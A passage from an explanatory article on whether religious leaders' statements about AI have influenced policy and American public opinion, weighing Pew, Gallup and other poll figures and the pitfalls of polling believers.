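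Religious leaders have changed policy most clearly in the organisations they run themselves. The American bishops decided in November 2026 not to invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. The decision will affect the AI race only if enough other investors do the same.

### Have the statements changed public opinion?

Americans' worry about AI rose sharply before most of these statements existed. The Pew Research Center regularly asks American adults whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In December 2022, 38 per cent of 11,004 adults were more concerned. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent of 11,201, and in June 2025 it was 50 per cent of 5,023.

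The jump in concern came in the months after ChatGPT's release. The Southern Baptists and the World Council of Churches both issued statements on AI in June 2023, but few people outside their churches would have noticed. Over the next two years, more religious leaders spoke about AI, but concern hardly changed. These surveys are too early to measure the effect of the encyclical, which reached far more people than any earlier statement.

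Religious leaders are likely to have more influence on their own congregations than on the country at large. The Institute for Security and Technology says they are among the most trusted voices in many communities, and that may be true within a congregation. But in a Gallup poll at the end of 2024, only 30 per cent of Americans rated the honesty of clergy as high or very high, about half the level at the start of the century.

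The polls that campaigners quote make it hard to tell whether believers worry more about AI than other people do. The headline figures from the Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 cover the whole population, and the Institute for Family Studies divided its results by how people had voted. Neither set of figures shows what Baptists or Muslims think, so a group that uses them to speak for believers is guessing at believers' views.

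Even a poll that asked about religion could mislead, because American churchgoers are older than average and older people are more worried about AI. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61 per cent of people aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 per cent of those under 30. A pollster would have to compare churchgoers with other people of the same age before attributing any extra worry to religion.

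The questions matter as much as the sample. Most people will tell a pollster that AI should be safe, and many will also say that America should lead. To learn what believers think about the race, a pollster would have to ask whether the United States should slow down if China agreed to do the same, and whether it should if China refused.
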